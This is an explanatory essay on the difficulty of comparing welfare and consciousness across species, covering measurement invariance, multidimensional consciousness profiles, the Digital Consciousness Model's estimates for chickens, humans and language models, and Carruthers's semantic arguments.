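The book *Weighing Animal Welfare* points out that governments and charities regularly make decisions that assume welfare can be compared between species. But there is no accepted method for doing so, because the usual tools compare animals only with others of their own species. Browning (2022), in *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare*, argues that different uses of welfare measures need different kinds of scale, and that an animal's feelings are suitable for measurement on all of them. Even if that is right, separate scales for hens and trout don't provide a way to convert between them.

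### When equal scores mean different things

A thermometer that reads 30 may be in a warmer place than one that reads 50, if the first uses Celsius and the second Fahrenheit, because 30 °C is 86 °F. Both thermometers work, but nobody can compare their readings without knowing how each scale relates to temperature. Psychologists say a test has *measurement invariance* when equal scores mean the same thing in every group that takes it.

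In the simplest case, an animal's test score is *a* + *b* × *level*, where *level* is how much the animal has of whatever the test measures, *a* is the score of an animal with none, and *b* is how much the score rises with each extra unit. Researchers can compare two species' scores directly only if *a* and *b* are the same for both. If *b* is the same but *a* differs, they can compare improvements, such as how much more one species gained from a bigger pen, but not how well off the animals are. If *b* differs too, they can't compare improvements either.

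To find out how much an animal wants something, researchers can make it work for access, for example by pushing open a weighted door. Suppose they tried this with a 2 kg hen and a 100 kg pig, and got these invented results:

| | Hen | Pig |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest door pushed to reach straw | 2 kg | 20 kg |
| The same, as a share of body weight | 100% | 20% |
| Heaviest door pushed to reach food after a day without any | 4 kg | 25 kg |
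| Door pushed for straw, as a share of door pushed for food | 50% | 80% |

The pig pushed a door ten times as heavy, but it is much bigger. Dividing by body weight puts the hen well ahead, but this overcorrects, because small animals are generally stronger for their size. Comparing how hard each animal pushed for straw with how hard it pushed for food avoids this problem, since the same animal pushed both doors, and it puts the pig ahead again. But it assumes that a day without food matters equally to both species. A snake that eats once a month would hardly push for food after one day, so by this measure anything else it wanted would seem enormously important.

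The animals' senses can also affect the score. A pig may smell the straw through a solid door while a hen has to see it, so the hen could score low only because she didn't know what was there. Researchers could fit a transparent door and let each animal work in a way that suits its body.

Even with all these corrections, the test would measure only how hard an animal will work, and two animals might work equally hard while one felt much less than the other. We can check two thermometers against each other by putting them in the same water, but nobody can put a hen and a pig in the same amount of distress. Two hens with similar scores probably have similar feelings. As with markers of consciousness, this assumption weakens as the animals become more different, and the comparisons governments and charities most need are often between very different animals.

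### Five dimensions

Perhaps researchers should give up on a single scale. Doctors often grade patients by level of consciousness, from coma up to full wakefulness, and it is tempting to place birds, fish, octopuses and bees along a similar line. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that this would be a mistake. They think the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", because experience can vary in several ways at once. They propose five dimensions, and a profile for each species:

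| Dimension | What varies | An experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the animal consciously perceives with a given sense | See how small a difference between two stimuli it can learn to respond to |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it weighs good against bad | See how much cold a rat will put up with for a sweeter drink |
| Unity | Whether it has a single perspective at any one time | Train it with one eye covered, then test it with the other |
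| Temporality | How far its experience joins up over time | See whether it plans for a future need without being trained to |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | See whether it uses its own experience to predict what others can see |

The eye experiment comes from work on split-brain patients. Birds naturally lack the connection between the halves of the brain that these patients have lost. Pigeons can transfer what they learn from one eye to the other when they see it in the part of the visual field that guides pecking, but nearly all fail when they see it in the upper and outer parts. Birch and colleagues therefore ask, without claiming to know, whether a bird might be two conscious subjects that cooperate closely, and whether an octopus, whose arms are partly independent of its brain, might be as many as nine.

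They suggest testing temporality with an illusion called *colour-phi*. When two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people see one dot that moves and changes colour halfway across. The brain has joined two separate events into one continuous event. Researchers could train an animal to give one response to moving dots and another to separate flashes, and also to signal whether a dot changes colour on the way. They would then show it the two flashes with shorter and shorter gaps between them. If it began to classify the flashes as a moving dot that changes colour, its brain would seem to be joining events as ours does.

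The selfhood experiment has already worked in apes. Only apes that had found out for themselves that a barrier was opaque expected that others could not see objects behind it. Birch and colleagues also list the mirror test, which they take to show a more basic awareness of one's own body.

Fine colour discrimination is evidence of rich conscious vision only if the animal sees consciously at all, since a camera can also distinguish very similar colours. Birch and colleagues suggest checking for conscious vision with trace conditioning or blindsight, but those methods have the weaknesses described earlier. It is therefore safest to read a profile as describing what an animal's experience is like if it has any.

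Profiles also depend on where researchers observe the animals. Kaufmann (2021), in *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness*, supports the framework but thinks it neglects evidence from outside controlled experiments. One example is Santino, a zoo chimpanzee who gathered and hid stones, sometimes making his own from concrete, and later threw them at visitors. He stayed calm while preparing and became agitated only when throwing. In the wild, male orangutans call in the direction they will travel, sometimes a day ahead. An experimenter who gives an animal an artificial task may find little planning because the animal has no reason to plan. Measurement invariance fails again if one species' score comes from years of observation and another's from a few laboratory sessions, because the gap between them may reflect the methods more than the animals.

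### Why profiles resist ranking

Suppose researchers overcame all this and scored two species from 1 to 5 on each dimension. Richness of perception can differ between senses, so the first column is for vision only. The scores are invented:

| | Perceptual richness | Evaluative richness | Unity | Temporality | Selfhood | Total | Total if perceptual richness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
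| Species A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Species B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

B leads by 14 to 13 with equal weights, but A leads by 18 to 16 if perceptual richness counts double. If perceptual richness has weight *w* and everything else has a weight of 1, A's total is 5*w* + 8 and B's is 2*w* + 12, so A leads whenever *w* is more than 4/3. No experiment on either animal could show whether the right weight is above or below 4/3.

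Agreeing on the weights wouldn't be enough either. The scores only put species in order, so a researcher could equally call the top grade 7 rather than 5. The order on every dimension would stay the same, but with equal weights A would now lead by 15 to 14. Researchers can rank two species without choosing weights only when one scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

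For *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness*, Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people who work in conservation about the species each worked with most. Participants answered 28 questions on ten dimensions, scored from 1 to 5, and the researchers added up the scores. They weighted the dimensions equally because nobody knows how much each one matters. But 28 questions can't be divided equally among ten dimensions, so in a simple sum some dimensions must have counted for more than others.

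Mammals got higher totals than birds or reptiles, but the common octopus, rated by only one person, got the highest. Each participant rated a single species, so an elephant keeper's 5 and a snake keeper's 5 may not mean the same thing. Yakhlef and colleagues sensibly warn readers to use the totals only to study what influences people's opinions, not to rank the animals.

One objection to the five dimensions is that they come from humans. Researchers know about blindsight, split brains and colour-phi because of what people said or did, and we notice mental time travel in ourselves. If octopuses vary in some way that has no human counterpart, the list would not include it.

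Yakhlef and colleagues think the approach helps overcome anthropocentrism, because it replaces broad definitions with specific abilities that are useful to animals. Profiles can also rank animals above humans in some respects. Birch and colleagues, for example, expect elephants to have much richer experiences of smell than humans. Starting from humans can also lead to questions about very unfamiliar minds, as when studies of split-brain patients prompted researchers to ask how many conscious subjects there are in an octopus.

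This is a good defence against the charge of putting humans at the top of a ladder, but a weaker defence of the choice of dimensions, since researchers may still be scoring animals on what matters to humans. Birch and colleagues say that no list could capture every interesting difference and invite others to revise theirs. Revision will help with differences people notice, but it is hard to see how anyone would notice a kind of experience they couldn't imagine.

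### A model with its weights on display

If weights are unavoidable, researchers can at least state them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, January 2026) states its weights. Its main aim is to estimate the probability that AI systems are conscious, but it also applies the model to chickens and humans.

Experts first estimate how likely it is that a creature has each of 206 indicators, such as consistent preferences. The model uses their answers to estimate which of 20 broader features the creature has, such as attention or intelligence. It then applies 13 views of consciousness, called stances. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, and others are looser ideas, such as the view that conscious creatures are those that resemble living things we already consider conscious. The stances differ in which features matter and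 how much, so each produces its own probability that the creature is conscious. Finally, the model averages the 13 probabilities, weighting them either equally or by how plausible 13 experts found each stance.

Every creature starts with the same one-in-six probability of being conscious, so differences in the results come only from the indicators. For chickens, the median result was 0.47 with equal weights and 0.49 with the experts' weights. The weights made little difference because the experts disagreed so much about which stances were plausible. The choice of stance mattered far more. The probability was 0.20 on the view that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states, but 0.82 on the view that it comes from controlling a body in pursuit of goals.

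Humans scored 0.85 overall and the language models of 2024 scored 0.08. But the language models scored higher than chickens on two stances, one based on complex thinking and the other on seeming like a person. Someone who trusted only those two stances would reverse the order of chickens and language models, just as doubling one weight reversed the order of A and B.

Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that the result for chickens may seem "suspiciously low", and give several reasons for it:

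- They chose a low starting probability. They estimate that the evidence multiplies the odds that chickens are conscious by about 4.6, which would turn a starting probability of 50% into roughly 82%.
- Some advocates of popular theories deny that chickens are conscious, and the average includes those theories.
- Each stance could demand more or less of a feature before counting it, and the researchers chose a middle course that may be too strict for chickens.
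- Many theories of consciousness were built for humans, so researchers may look for features that are easy to find in humans.

The last reason is the most troubling because the others are choices that users of the model can change. For example, users who think the sceptical theories are wrong can set the weight of those theories to zero. But a feature that nobody thought to look for in chickens isn't in the model for them to adjust.

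The figure of 0.47 can seem low only to someone who already thinks chickens are conscious, because nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. Shiller and colleagues check their model partly by asking whether its results for familiar creatures are plausible. This is a reasonable way to catch gross errors, but it relies on the intuitions that an explicit model might have been expected to replace.

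The researchers warn against concluding that chickens have about a 50% chance of being conscious. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as that the evidence for consciousness is stronger in chickens than in language models. This order held for every shared starting probability they tried. But the answers came from 16 experts for language models, only two for chickens, and the researchers themselves for humans. If these groups understood "consistent preferences" differently, the same answer would mean different things. The model also treats related indicators as separate evidence more often than it should, so it may count some evidence twice.

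The model treats consciousness as either present or absent, so a chicken's score of 0.47 is an estimate of the probability that chickens are conscious, not of how conscious they are. An animal with a low probability of consciousness could still suffer terribly if it is conscious.

### Is there a fact to compare?

All these comparisons assume that a chicken either has experiences or doesn't, even if nobody can find out which. The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that there is a fact either way.

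*The Negative Semantic Argument* (Carruthers, 2020) starts from the claim that experience is all-or-nothing. Someone half asleep may have dim and muddled experiences, but it is definitely like something to be half asleep. *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* (Barcellos, 2025) explains the claim by comparing baldness, which has borderline cases, with squareness, which doesn't. Carruthers thinks experience is like squareness.

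He also accepts a version of global workspace theory on which a conscious experience is just a certain kind of information that the brain has broadcast to its systems for planning, speaking and reflecting. In humans this broadcast also seems to be all-or-nothing, because brain activity either crosses a threshold and spreads widely or does neither. But other animals have only some of these systems, or simpler versions of them, so their minds resemble ours only in some respects.

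Carruthers thinks that experience doesn't come in degrees, so we can't say that a monkey is largely conscious and a salmon slightly. He therefore needs a point at which an animal's mind resembles ours closely enough to count as conscious. He argues that our concept of experience doesn't supply one, since each of us forms it by attending to what our own experiences are like. Any cut-off scientists used would be their own choice.

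*The Positive Semantic Argument* gives another argument. Someone moving to a new city might say, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live!", without being able to explain exactly why. Another neighbourhood is of the same sort if they would judge it so on seeing it. Similarly, when we ask whether a monkey has states like *this*, we are asking how we would judge its states if our own way of judging were at work in its mind. But a monkey that could reflect on its own experiences in this way would have a very different mind from the monkey we were asking about.

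Carruthers doesn't think we lose anything by giving up the question, because if we knew everything about how a salmon's mind works and how it differs from ours, there would be nothing left to find out. Eric Thomson objected in a comment on the earlier post that experiences are real, so a theory that can't say which creatures have them is incomplete. Carruthers replied that this counts against the theory only if experience is something beyond what we can describe from the outside. They disagree mainly about whether it is, and no experiment on salmon would settle that.

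Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accepts more of Carruthers's starting points than some critics do, but accuses him of a double standard. Most people find it intuitive that experience has no degrees and that there is a definite answer about whether an animal has it. Carruthers gives up the second intuition but treats the first as something no future science could overturn. Birch adds that consciousness may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely share. That is possible, but researchers would need a reason to call some parts of the human system the core and others extras.

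In a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, the book in which Carruthers sets out his full case, Simon suggests that a word can refer to a real category in nature even when its users couldn't say where the category ends. "Experience" might pick out the most natural category nearby, such as brain networks that coordinate the mind around one set of information. There would then be a fact about whether salmon have experiences, even though we wouldn't know it. Carruthers considers this category, which would include many animals, but argues that we don't use our concepts of experience to refer to natural categories. Simon replies that those concepts might refer to one whether or not we intend it.

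*The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020) contains a different objection, that the argument would also imply that there are no facts about human consciousness. Carruthers can reply that other adults can reflect on their experiences, so his test gives a definite answer for them. But it gives no definite answer for babies, and he accepts that there is no fact about whether they are conscious either. Most people are more certain that a baby with colic feels something than of any premise in the argument, which is a good reason to suspect that one of the premises is false.

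In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, Bayne (2026) raises the broader question of whether "consciousness" belongs in science at all. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and even English before the seventeenth century had no word for consciousness in the sense of subjective experience. In Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, the nearest word also covers awareness of one's dependence on other people and nature.

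Bayne points out that the lack of a word for consciousness in these languages proves nothing, since they had no word for quarks either. But "consciousness" may group things that have no underlying nature in common, or leave out things that belong with them. If so, a hen and a trout might share one of the things we call consciousness and differ in another, and it would be a mistake to ask which is more conscious.

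If "consciousness" covers several things, as "hepatitis" turned out to cover several diseases, researchers will need to compare hens and trout on each of them separately. It could still be true that a hook hurts the trout, just as hepatitis patients were no less ill after the discovery.
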